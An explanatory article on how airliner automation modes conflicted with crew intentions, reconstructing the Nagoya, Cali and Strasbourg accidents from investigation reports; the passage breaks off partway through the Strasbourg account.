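# Shared goals between flight crews and cockpit automation: lessons from the airline accidents of the 1990s

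## In what sense does an aircraft's automation have goals?

Cockpit automation is the equipment that can steer an airliner, set its engine power and guide it along a route while the pilots supervise. By the early 1990s it could fly most of a trip, from shortly after takeoff to the landing. In several accidents of that decade, including Strasbourg in 1992, Nagoya in 1994 and Cali in 1995, the equipment worked as designed and still took the aircraft somewhere the crew did not want to go. Some engineers who studied such crashes described them as conflicts between the crew's goals and the automation's. Whether "goal" is more than a figure of speech here depends on what the equipment does and how pilots instruct it.

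### The equipment and its controls

The oldest part of an aircraft's automation is the autopilot, which moves the flight controls. A Federal Aviation Administration circular in the Federal Register (1997) defines it as a system that automatically controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (the bank of the wings) and, in some aircraft, yaw (nose left or right). According to *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), the first autopilots only kept the wings level, and the one Wiley Post used on his 1933 solo flight around the world steadied all three axes. Later models could hold a heading that the pilot had chosen, then an altitude, and after precision radio beacons arrived around 1950, they could follow a beam down to the runway.

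The autothrottle sets engine thrust. How it divides the work with the autopilot changes during a flight, which often causes confusion. A descending aircraft can hold its speed by changing power or by raising and lowering its nose. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) describes how the two systems are paired. When the autothrottle holds the airspeed, the autopilot can use the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose) to hold an altitude or a rate of descent. When the autothrottle holds a fixed thrust, or idle, the autopilot has to hold the airspeed with the nose, and the aircraft descends at whatever rate results.

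The flight director computes the pitch and roll that would bring the aircraft onto the chosen path and displays them as guide bars. A pilot can follow the bars by hand, since the flight director does not move the controls itself. The flight management computer stores the planned route, including speeds and altitudes, and sends guidance to the autopilot. Once it is guiding the aircraft, it can work through a long sequence of targets with no further input from the crew.

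Pilots give the automation instructions in two places. The mode control panel, at the top centre of the instrument panel, has knobs for setting a speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed, and buttons for choosing what the autopilot should do with those settings. Pilots use this panel when, for example, a controller asks for an immediate left turn. The control display unit is a keyboard with a small screen, one for each pilot, through which the crew enters the route to the destination into the flight management computer.

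A pilot reads the flight mode annunciator to find out what the automation is currently doing. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes it as a region, usually above the primary flight display, that shows which modes are in force and which are armed, meaning ready to take over when some condition is met. The targets may appear elsewhere. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how airline pilots used this equipment. Some pilots told them that panel targets were in plain view, while those in the flight management computer could be several pages deep in the keyboard unit. Much of what follows on modes comes from their collected papers, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*.

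### Modes

A mode is a setting that determines which targets the automation pursues and how it interprets the pilot's inputs. For example, flight level change mode on the MD-80, a twin-engine airliner, makes the aircraft climb or descend to the selected altitude and level off there. Vertical speed mode holds a rate of climb or descent and has no target altitude, so the aircraft does not level off. According to Aviation Today, pilots who adjusted the vertical speed just to smooth out the approach to an altitude switched modes by doing so, which removed their selected altitude as a target.

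An aircraft is usually in more than one mode at once. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto treat a mode as a system's "manner of behavior" and point out that each component has its own set of modes, so a full description of the automation at any moment lists all the active ones. On an airliner, that list includes at least a pitch mode, a roll mode and an autothrottle mode.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots could enter a descent as either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and the same display showed both. A setting for 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one for 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path descends about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who means to set 2.5 degrees while the system is in vertical speed mode descends nearly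 four times as fast as intended.

Automation can also change mode by itself. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues call this an indirect mode change, which they define as one that occurs without any explicit command from the operator. "Without an immediately preceding command" may be more accurate, since the pilot has often set up the change some minutes earlier. Many such changes are routine, like the switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its selected level. Others are protective. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects a rate of climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which gives priority to controlling airspeed. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply even though nobody has touched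 a control.

The flight mode annunciator does not necessarily help here. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed a partly invented flight management system modelled on an MD-11 pilot's guide. In a descent at excessive speed, the system levelled the aircraft off, waited for it to slow and then resumed the descent. The annunciator did not change during this sequence, and the only sign was a speed warning on the keyboard unit. The example proves nothing about real MD-11s, but it shows how an indirect mode change can occur without appearing on the display that pilots would naturally check.

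### Goals in people and in machines

Ken Funk, an engineer at Oregon State University, began with a theory of how pilots manage their tasks, which covered only what people do. Funk and Braune (1999) explain in *The AgendaManager* that this was no longer enough because machines had taken over part of the work, and their goals could conflict with those of people. Funk therefore needed one vocabulary to describe both people and machines.

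He defines an actor as any entity whose actions control or change the state of the aircraft or its subsystems. Pilots, the autopilot and the flight management computer are all actors. Oregon State University's *A Functional Model of Agenda Management* lists displays, sensors and radios as resources that actors use, rather than as actors. He defines a goal as whatever represents an actor's intent to bring the aircraft or one of its subsystems into some state, or to keep it there; the representation may be "mental, electronic, or even mechanical". A function is the process an actor carries out to achieve a goal, and a task is a function carried out by a human. Human goals arise from planning and decisions, while a machine's goals come from computation or from what somebody has entered.

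Despite the word "intent" in that definition, Funk's scheme does not require a machine to want or understand anything. An autopilot descending to 8,000 feet stores that number, compares it with the measured altitude and moves the elevators until the two agree. It does not store the reason someone chose the number, and it would descend towards 800 feet in the same way. A "mechanical" goal is even simpler, as in the early autopilots that Billings describes, where a spinning gyroscope supplied the heading to hold. Here, a goal means a state of the aircraft that a pilot or an automated system is acting to reach or keep.

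A target that a pilot enters becomes a goal of the automation only when a mode is acting on it and the control surfaces or the engines start to follow it. In a simulator study with twenty airline pilots, Sarter and Woods saw several enter a new target and wait for the aircraft to respond. It did not, because they had not activated any mode that would use the target.

For studying accidents, it is more useful to treat the automation as having its own goals than to attribute them all to the pilot, because the aircraft responds to the goal in the machine, whoever was to blame for putting it there. One could reasonably prefer the second description, and Billings writes of the pilot setting the goals and one layer of automation directing another in meeting them. The two descriptions are equivalent when a flight goes to plan, but they differ when the state the pilot has in mind is not the one stored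 in the machine. If only the pilot has goals, there is then a single goal and a faulty instruction. On Funk's account there are two active goals, which can be compared and found incompatible. His group's glossary, Oregon State University's *Agenda Management Model A1 Node*, gives every actor its own agenda (its goals and the work in hand to achieve them) and allows that these agendas may not be consistent.

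### Nine thousand feet and eight thousand feet

Funk gives an example of how small the error can be. An air traffic controller clears a crew to slow to 240 knots, keep a heading of 070 degrees and descend to 9,000 feet. The pilot reads the clearance back correctly but then enters 8,000 feet when setting up the autopilot.

Suppose the aircraft starts down from 12,000 feet. Its nose is low, its altitude is falling, the annunciator shows a proper descent mode, and all the equipment is working. For the first 3,000 feet, the crew's goal and the autopilot's goal call for the same behaviour, so even careful observation of the aircraft gives no hint that they differ. The difference first shows at 9,000 feet, where the aircraft should level off but keeps descending. At 1,500 feet per minute, the crew then has 40 seconds before the aircraft reaches 8,000 feet, a level that the controller may have assigned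 to another aircraft.

A goal conflict exists when crew and automation are acting towards incompatible goals, whether or not anyone has noticed. This one began when the autopilot started working towards the wrong altitude, before the aircraft reached 9,000 feet. It was in a sense visible from then on, since the window on the panel read 8,000, but the 9,000 was in the pilot's memory and in a radio exchange that had already ended. An ordinary cockpit of the time had no device that held both figures and could compare them. The AgendaManager, the experimental cockpit aid for which Funk's group worked out these definitions, was an attempt to provide one.

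The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that pilots be able to answer certain questions at any time, including "What did I tell the aircraft to do?" and "Is the aircraft doing what I told it to do?" In Funk's example, the answer to the second question is yes throughout the descent. Only the first question exposes the error, and only if the pilot answers it by reading the window, because a pilot who answers from memory will say 9,000.

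No mode changed in this story either. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, reviewed a range of conflicts between crews and automation and concluded that in all of them the autopilot interfered with the pilot's goal through "hidden" mode transitions. This account fits many incidents but is too narrow to be general, because entering a wrong digit in the right mode also produces a goal conflict.

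### Failure, opposition and unintended instructions

Different kinds of automation accidents need different remedies. Some are equipment failures. Billings cites a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, whose crews had apparently not checked that their aircraft were properly configured for takeoff. The automatic warnings that should have caught the omission had failed or were out of action. A warning system that isn't working pursues no goal, so it has none that conflicts with the crew's. The remedy is better maintenance, a backup or a more careful checklist.

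Billings puts accidents in a separate group if the automation worked as designed but was in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. These accidents involve a goal conflict, which can take two forms.

In one form of conflict, the pilot pushes or pulls on the controls to get the aircraft where it should go while the autopilot, still engaged, steers it somewhere else. This happened at Nagoya, where the crew was trying to land while the autopilot was flying a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The Flight Safety Foundation tells crews not to override an autopilot by hand, except where their manuals allow it, and to disconnect it when the aircraft leaves the intended path. The pilot can at least tell that something is wrong, though not necessarily what.

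In the other form, the automation carries out an instruction that the crew did not mean to give, and the crew does not resist because they have not noticed. The descent to 8,000 feet is one example. Another is the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set before. On that aircraft, this also switched the automation into open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by lowering the nose. Selecting a lower altitude at any other point in the descent would not have done this. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

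The boundary between these two forms is not sharp. Funk, Cha and colleagues note in *Development and Evaluation of an Aid to Facilitate Agenda Management* that the Nagoya crew had set off the go-around by accident, so the struggle over the controls began with an instruction nobody intended. The two forms differ in what the crew did next and in how much they could learn from the aircraft's behaviour.

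It also matters which machine had the unwanted goal, though accounts of these accidents often refer to "the computer" or "the flight management system" as if the automation were one machine. At Cali it was the flight management computer, which the crew had inadvertently directed to the wrong navigational fix. At Nagoya it was the autopilot, in a mode that did not depend on the stored route, so a crew checking that route for the source of the trouble would have found nothing wrong.

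## Why did the crew and the autopilot work against each other at Nagoya?

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, Japan, on the evening of 26 April 1994. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found no aircraft fault or weather condition that had contributed to the crash. The flight recorders survived, so the investigators could follow almost second by second how the crew's attempt to land conflicted with the autopilot's go-around.

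### From the go lever to the stall

The first officer was flying. He had 1,624 hours' experience, 1,034 of them on this type. During the descent, the captain had told him to make his own decisions. At 20:11:36 local time, he switched off both autopilots to fly the approach by hand. The aircraft flew at about 140 knots along the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway at three degrees.

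At 20:14:05, passing 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around. This small lever sits below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a hand pulling back the thrust. The investigators thought he might have mistaken it for the button that disconnects the autothrottle, or caught it while adjusting the power, but they could not establish which. Thrust rose, the flight director changed to go-around mode, and the aircraft drifted above the glide path and levelled off. Within seconds the captain noticed and said, "You triggered the go lever," and then, "Disengage it."

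Both pilots still wanted to land. At 20:14:18 one of them engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the investigators could not tell whether the captain did it, ordered it or knew of it. The investigators suggested that the crew meant to select land mode and have the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too.

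The autopilots began to move the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface at the tail, towards its nose-up limit. The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward, and the captain urged him to "Push more, push more, push more." The captain also pointed out twice that they were in go-around mode. With the thrust reduced, the aircraft was descending at about 1,000 feet per minute, much as the crew wanted, so they could tell little from its path about what was happening at the tail.

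The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49. That ended the goal conflict, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. Two seconds later he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

As the aircraft slowed, its wings met the air at an increasingly steep angle. At 20:14:57 this set off "alpha floor", an automatic protection against stalling that applies full thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. The captain took over at 20:15:03, pushed the wheel fully forward, reduced the thrust and asked, "What's the matter with this?" Eight seconds after taking over, he gave up the landing, called "Go lever" and increased the thrust again.

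The captain now wanted to go around, as the autopilots had been set to do a minute earlier, but having the same goal no longer helped. Adding thrust and retracting the flaps both raised the nose further. The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon, the speed fell below 75 knots and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the go-around lever.

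The table lists the recorded angles of the two tail surfaces alongside the goals of the crew and the autopilot. The heights are pressure altitudes, and at 500 feet the aircraft was about 360 feet above the ground.

| Time | Height | Elevators (nose-down) | Stabilizer (nose-up) | What the crew wanted | What the automation was set to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 0.3° | 5.3° | Stay on the glide path | Go-around thrust and guidance, once the lever moved |
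| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 3.5° | 5.3° | Return to the glide path | Climb away, with both autopilots now engaged |
| 20:14:37 | 880 ft | 8.5° | 12.3° | Continue down to land | Climb away |
| 20:14:49 | 700 ft | 9.9° | 12.3° | Continue down to land | Autopilots off |
| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 9.9° | 12.3° | Continue down to land | Prevent a stall by adding full thrust |
| 20:15:11 | 600 ft | 14.1° | 12.3° | Climb away | Give the go-around thrust the captain called for |

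### Why pushing the wheel made things worse

Pushing or pulling the control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabilizer. The whole stabilizer also tilts, to trim the aircraft. When it is set correctly, the aircraft holds its attitude with the elevators in line with the stabilizer and no force on the wheel. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the surface area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabilizer one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

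A push of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the wheel disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode or in land mode below 400 feet. In those modes, a push of about 20 kilograms freed the elevators from the autopilot's motor, which took hold again when the pilot let go. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept control of the stabilizer.

When the first officer pushed the control column, he took control of the elevator but left the autopilots in control of the stabilizer, which has a stronger effect on pitch. The aircraft was not climbing as go-around mode required, so the autopilots trimmed the stabilizer nose-up. As the nose tended to rise, he pushed harder, and the two surfaces moved further in opposite directions until the stabilizer reached its limit.

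After the crash, Airbus told operators that it had provided this override so that pilots could momentarily overcome an autopilot that had driven a control hard over. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a later review, identifies the design assumption that crews would not make long or continuous inputs with the automation engaged. At Nagoya, however, the autopilots were working properly, and the push lasted as long as they were engaged.

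The first officer seems to have pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times while the autopilots were engaged, probably to relieve the force on the wheel, but this had no effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1994), told the FAA in a letter that August that the switch disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but that in land and go-around modes it neither disconnected the autopilot nor moved the stabilizer.

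The crew seem to have tried to change from go-around mode to land mode by using the land button alone. This could not work because a pilot first had to select another pitch mode and another roll mode to leave go-around mode completely. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual misleading on this point. A pilot who changed only the pitch mode would see "GO AROUND" disappear from the annunciator although part of the function was still active.

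The crew could disconnect the automation and correct the trim. A button on either control wheel disconnected both autopilots. Turning the trim wheel by hand overrode the automatic trim, and once the autopilots were off, the trim switch worked again. But a pilot would use the trim only if he knew the stabilizer was the problem. After taking over, the captain used the switch in short bursts, which the investigators took as a sign that he did not know this.

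### What the crew could see and feel

The annunciator correctly showed go-around mode, and the captain read it aloud at 20:14:30 and again at 20:14:45. So the crew knew of the unwanted mode well before the stall, but they did not manage to change it or connect it with the force on the wheel. The captain did not check whether his instruction to disengage had worked, and the first officer did not report that he could not carry it out.

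It is uncertain whether the captain knew the autopilots were engaged. The investigators considered that he might not have noticed, or that he thought the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. They also considered that he might have believed a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, perhaps because of his experience on the Boeing 747. The A300 may have encouraged that belief, because it let pilots help the autopilot by pressing lightly on the wheel while it was capturing the glide path.

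The stabilizer was harder to monitor than the mode. Two indicators on the pedestal between the pilots showed its position, and two striped trim wheels beside the indicators turned as it moved. A pilot looking out at a runway cannot see the indicators or the wheels, and the cockpit was dark. A warning sound, the "whooler", played when a pilot trimmed continuously but not when the autopilot trimmed.

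Airbus had designed the sound to cover both. According to British accident investigators, the UK aviation authority had asked the company to reduce excessive use of the warning during automatic landings. Airbus responded by removing it whenever an autopilot was in command. The Japanese investigators thought that a continuous warning would have led the crew to suspect something and check the system.

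That left the force on the wheel, which only the first officer could feel until the captain took over. The first officer did not mention it until after he had disconnected the autopilots. The investigators attributed his silence partly to stress, because he had made the original mistake and the captain had been giving him one instruction after another since then.

### Earlier conflicts of the same kind

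Pilots and autopilots had moved the elevators and stabilizer against each other on Airbus aircraft at least three times before.

On 1 March 1985, an A300-600 reached its selected altitude of 4,200 feet, and the autopilot began to hold it there. The crew evidently believed the autopilot was off and pushed the nose down to keep descending. The stabilizer ran to its nose-up limit. When the crew added power, the nose rose to 24 degrees before the captain took over and trimmed by hand.

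An incident at Helsinki on 9 January 1989 began almost exactly as Nagoya did. The captain of an A300B4 triggered the go levers by accident at 860 feet. He pushed the control column forward to resist the climb because he thought a sudden pull-up would be unpleasant for the passengers. The stabilizer moved to 8 degrees nose-up. When he later decided to go around, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. This crew turned the manual trim wheel and recovered.

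The most violent case was at Moscow on 11 February 1991. Air traffic control told the crew of an Interflug A310 to go around, and they deliberately selected go-around mode. The aircraft was light and climbed fast, so the pilot pushed the control column forward to make the climb less steep. The crew and the autopilot were both carrying out a go-around, and their inputs conflicted only over how steeply to climb.

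The push moved the elevators to 14 degrees nose-down, and the autopilot responded with 12 degrees of nose-up stabilizer. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot automatically changed mode to capture the selected altitude. In the new mode the pilot's push did disconnect it, but the stabilizer was still far out of position. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again, repeating the cycle until it reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew still believed the autopilot was on. They regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally activating the electric trim.

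At both Moscow and Nagoya, the autopilot was off before the aircraft stalled. Disconnecting it helps most when the crew's inputs first conflict with the autopilot's, before the autopilot has moved the stabilizer.

### What Airbus had offered, and how urgently

Airbus responded to each incident, at first mostly with information. In 1985 it issued a bulletin about overriding the autopilot. In 1988 it introduced the 15-kilogram disconnect for new A300-600s, but excluded go-around mode and the last part of land mode. After Helsinki it explained the danger at a conference for operators and added a caution to the A300-600 manual. In June 1991, after Moscow, it issued a bulletin describing how a pilot who pushed the control column during an automatic go-around could drive the stabilizer the other way and lose speed.

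The caution was hard to apply because the manual presented the override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally, but also warned pilots not to work against the autopilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission pointed out that pilots could read this as both recommending and prohibiting the override. A crew that suspected a malfunction had no criterion for deciding which applied.

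The two pilots' training differed. After the Moscow incident, the simulator course in France gained an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around. The first officer's record from late 1992 lists it as completed, but the investigators could not find out what he had practised. The captain trained on a simulator in Thailand, with a checklist that did not include the exercise. According to French and Taiwanese officials, that simulator did not reproduce the override in go-around mode. China Airlines had used a report on the Moscow incident in training, but that was before either pilot was assigned to the aircraft.

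On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued Service Bulletin A300-22-6021, which offered new flight control computer software that would let a 15-kilogram push also disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", the second of four levels of urgency, below "Mandatory". It advised operators to make the change at the earliest opportunity, but the reason it gave was "operational benefits and/or passenger comfort", from which an airline could not have learned that an A310 had pitched up almost to vertical over Moscow.

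China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993. It accepted the modification but judged from the classification that it was not urgent, and decided to have each computer modified when it next needed repair. This plan could have seemed reasonable, since the airline had sent twelve of these computers for repair in the previous two calendar years. But it sent none between the bulletin's publication and the crash. The Singapore repair shop it used did not start making the modification until December 1993, so even an airline that acted promptly would have had only about four months before the crash.

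The modification would probably have prevented the accident. The investigators concluded that the autopilots would have disconnected before the aircraft went badly out of trim. The forces involved support this conclusion, since a pilot needed about 20 kilograms of force to override the elevators, more than the 15 that would have disconnected the autopilots.

### The investigators' causes

The Japanese investigators listed twelve causes, which they said had acted as a chain or in combination:

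1. The first officer triggered the go lever by accident, and its design made this possible in normal use of the thrust lever.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was active, and continued the approach.
3. The first officer kept pushing the wheel on the captain's instructions, despite the strong resistance.
4. The stabilizer moved against the elevators and put the aircraft badly out of trim.
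5. No warning alerted the crew directly to this.
6. Neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override, and unclear descriptions in the Airbus manual contributed.
7. The captain misjudged the situation, took over late and did not take appropriate action.
8. Alpha floor added thrust while the aircraft was out of trim, which pitched it up and left less time and fewer options for recovery.
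9. Neither pilot was sufficiently aware of the state of the flight after the captain took over.
10. The two pilots coordinated poorly.
11. The aircraft did not have the modification offered in the 1993 bulletin.
12. Airbus did not class that bulletin as mandatory, and the French authority did not promptly order operators to comply with it.

The investigators listed twelve causes without ranking them. Five (2, 3, 7, 9 and 10) concern the crew alone, and the others involve the design, the manual or the missing modification, in two cases alongside a crew error. The list does not really support the FAA review's description of the investigation as focused primarily on flight crew error.

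The investigators also found that the pilots' training was insufficient for such a complicated system, though they doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews for an emergency like this one. They recommended that China Airlines improve its training, its division of tasks between pilots and its rules for when a captain should take over. They also recommended that Airbus revise the disconnect and override functions, prevent a long override from putting the aircraft out of trim, warn pilots of stabilizer movement and rewrite the relevant parts of the manual.

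### The American recommendations and the changes that followed

The NTSB had not waited for the Japanese report. Its letter of 31 August 1994 made three recommendations to the FAA:

- A-94-164: train A300 and A310 crews, at once and regularly thereafter, on the danger of opposing the autopilot by hand in land or go-around mode.
- A-94-165: review the automatic flight controls and modify them as necessary, so that a specified input from the pilot disconnects the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode.
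- A-94-166: require an alert that pilots will notice whenever the stabilizer is moving, whatever is moving it.

According to the letter, several kinds of pilot input could disconnect the autopilot on Boeing and Douglas airliners, including force on the control column and use of the trim switch. These protections worked at all altitudes and in all modes, including land and go-around. Only the Airbus A300 and A310 appeared to lack a stabilizer warning. Either an automatic disconnect or an alert would probably have prevented the crash, according to the letter.

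The NTSB also objected to the 400-foot limit in Airbus's modification. Airbus argued that pilots needed only slight inputs below that height, and that even if they fought the autopilot, the forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB replied that the stabilizer could still reach its limit in the time available. The Japanese investigators noted that a pilot who held the nose down during a go-around begun very low would still be overriding an engaged autopilot.

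By then Airbus and the authorities had acted. On 3 May 1994, a week after the crash, Taiwan's civil aviation authority ordered China Airlines to complete the modification, which it did by 7 September. The airline also rechecked all its pilots' proficiency. On 5 May, Airbus wrote to operators that pilots should never keep working against an engaged autopilot, and should expect an out-of-trim aircraft if they disconnected it after doing so.

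On 17 August the French authority made the new software compulsory within 24 months. The FAA's order took effect on 2 November and allowed only 60 days. Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory in December. These orders covered the software and the manuals, but did not require the stabilizer alert that the NTSB wanted. The 400-foot limit also remained, and appears in the revised manual page of April 1995.

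A better autopilot disconnect could not prevent every such upset either. On 24 September 1994, the captain of an A310 was flying an approach to Paris Orly by hand, with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. When the aircraft exceeded its flap speed limit by two knots, the automation switched to level change mode, with a target of 4,000 feet that the crew had set in case of a missed approach. The power levers moved forward, but the crew did not recognise the mode change. The captain pushed on the wheel but trimmed the stabilizer nose-up himself. The nose rose to about 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered at 830 feet.

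## How did the aircraft at Cali and Strasbourg follow instructions their crews did not intend?

At Nagoya, the first officer could feel a force opposing him. The crews at Cali and Strasbourg had no such clue, because they never pushed against the autopilot. At Cali a pilot entered one letter, and at Strasbourg the captain probably entered two digits. Each entry gave the automation an instruction that the crew did not intend.

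### Cali: a late change of runway

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain north-east of Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found no fault in the aircraft and ruled out the weather as a factor (*Cali Accident Report*, 1996).

Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow north-south valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The flight had left Miami nearly two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time, apparently to protect the cabin crew's rest period. He had flown to Cali 13 times and was handling the radio. The first officer, who was flying the plane, had never been there.

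The crew expected to fly south past the airport, turn back and land on runway 01. At 21:34:59 the controller cleared them to the Cali radio beacon, south of the airport, and asked them to report passing Tulua, a beacon about 33 nautical miles north of the airport. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered that route in the flight management computer. On this aircraft, a "direct to" command removed every point along the way from the display, including Tulua. Boeing had developed software that kept such points visible, but American Airlines had not installed it on this 757.

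At 21:36:31 the controller offered runway 19, which the crew could reach by continuing straight down the valley. The pilots took four seconds to decide. "Yeah, we'll have to scramble to get down," the first officer said. "We can do it." They had to find and study another chart, reprogram the computer and lose height faster. They extended the speedbrakes, panels that rise from the top of the wings, to steepen the descent.

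About a minute later, the captain asked to go direct to Rozo and then fly the Rozo arrival. The Rozo beacon is at the end of that arrival, about two miles from the runway, so a crew could not sensibly fly there first. The controller answered "affirmative". He later told investigators that the request made little sense, but he did not have enough English to question it.

### Two beacons called R

The approach chart labelled the Rozo beacon "R", the letter it transmitted in Morse code. One of the pilots selected R in the flight management computer, but Aeronautica Civil could not establish which pilot.

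The Colombian government had given the identifier R to two beacons, Rozo and Romeo, and both transmitted on 274 kilohertz. Jeppesen Sanderson supplied the airline with its charts and with the computer's navigation database. The charts used the government's identifiers, but the database followed an industry standard, ARINC 424, which did not allow two beacons in the same country to share an identifier. Jeppesen gave the R to Romeo because it was in Bogotá, the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name.

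When a pilot typed R, the computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, the nearest first. Romeo was at the top. Rozo was not on the list, and pilots could bring it up only by typing "ROZO". Pilots usually want the nearest beacon, so choosing the first entry was a reasonable habit.

The two goals were far apart. According to the database coordinates, Rozo is about 31 nautical miles south-south-west of Tulua, down the valley, while Romeo is about 132 nautical miles east-north-east of it, across the mountains. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line ran off the map towards Bogotá. Once they pressed "execute", the line turned solid magenta and the simulated aircraft turned to follow it. American Airlines required its pilots to check the coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before executing such a change, but this crew did neither.

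### How the crew found out

The 757 turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked, "Uh, where are we?" The pilots then tried to find the Tulua beacon, which was already behind them. The display did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them, and the captain kept searching for Tulua through the computer.

The Cali crew realised they were off course and turned right, but they had not discovered what had caused the error. Aeronautica Civil found that they did not know the R on the chart and the R in the computer were different beacons. The computer's memory, recovered from the wreckage, still had R in the route.

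The earlier turn had taken the aircraft well east of its proper course and put a ridge between it and the runway. Turning back did not undo this, much as disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya did not restore the stabilizer. At 21:41:15 the ground proximity warning system, which measures the height above the ground directly below, sounded. Within two seconds the engines were accelerating, and the first officer pulled the nose up until the stall warning came on. Neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes. The aircraft hit trees near the summit at about 8,900 feet, and the voice recording ended 13 seconds after the alarm began.

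An initial performance study found that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting the escape, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and still climbing, and might well have cleared the ridge. If the crew had also controlled the pitch perfectly, it could have been 300 feet higher. Investigators could not settle the question with simulator tests because they were unable to reproduce the flight exactly.

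The speedbrakes were also following an instruction that no longer matched the crew's goal, though the pilots had meant it when they gave it. The aircraft could have detected that conflict without a detailed model of the crew's plans. Aeronautica Civil could not identify any situation where a pilot would need speedbrakes at maximum power, and some other airliners retracted them automatically when the pilot applied full thrust. Boeing's engineers warned, however, that doing this on the 757 could make the nose pitch unexpectedly.

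### Who was responsible for the crash at Cali

All four of the probable causes that Aeronautica Civil listed concern the crew:

- They did not plan or carry out the approach adequately, and they used the automation poorly.
- They did not break off the approach despite many signs that they should.
- They lost track of their height, the terrain and the position of the beacons.
- They did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing.

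The contributing factors at Cali were the crew's hurry, the extended speedbrakes, software that removed intermediate points from the display, and names that differed between the database and the charts. The investigators cleared the controller. Simmon (1998), in *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned*, identified 27 errors, so the wrong beacon was only one of many problems.

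American Airlines settled with many of the Cali victims' families, then sued Honeywell, which made the flight management computer, and Jeppesen, which supplied its navigation database, for a contribution. In June 2000 a federal jury in Miami assigned 75% of the fault to the airline, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell.

### Strasbourg: an angle or a rate

Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, hit a wooded mountain near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992, in darkness and cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) contains the findings of the government commission that investigated the crash.

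This crew also changed their approach late. The captain had planned to follow a radio beam down towards runway 23 and then circle round to land in the other direction, on runway 05. When the controller warned that departing traffic would delay them, he chose the full procedure for runway 05 instead, which meant flying away from the airport and turning back. The controller then offered radar guidance to shorten the route. The approach to runway 05 had no beam to guide the descent, so the pilot had to start down 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon and set the slope himself. The captain briefed this correctly, converting the 5.5% gradient on the chart into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

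The controller's radar guidance and the captain's choice of headings left the aircraft to one side of the approach track. The pilots were busy correcting this and extending the flaps when the captain started the descent at 18:19:39 UTC. He started it in the right place, but the aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The commission gave the proper rate as about 800 feet per minute.

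The A320 had the kind of shared display that Sarter and Woods described. Descent angles and descent rates appeared in the same window, and pilots set both with the same knob. In flight path angle mode, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3". In vertical speed mode, the window left out the last two zeros, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33". The letters that identified the mode were a third of the size of the digits.

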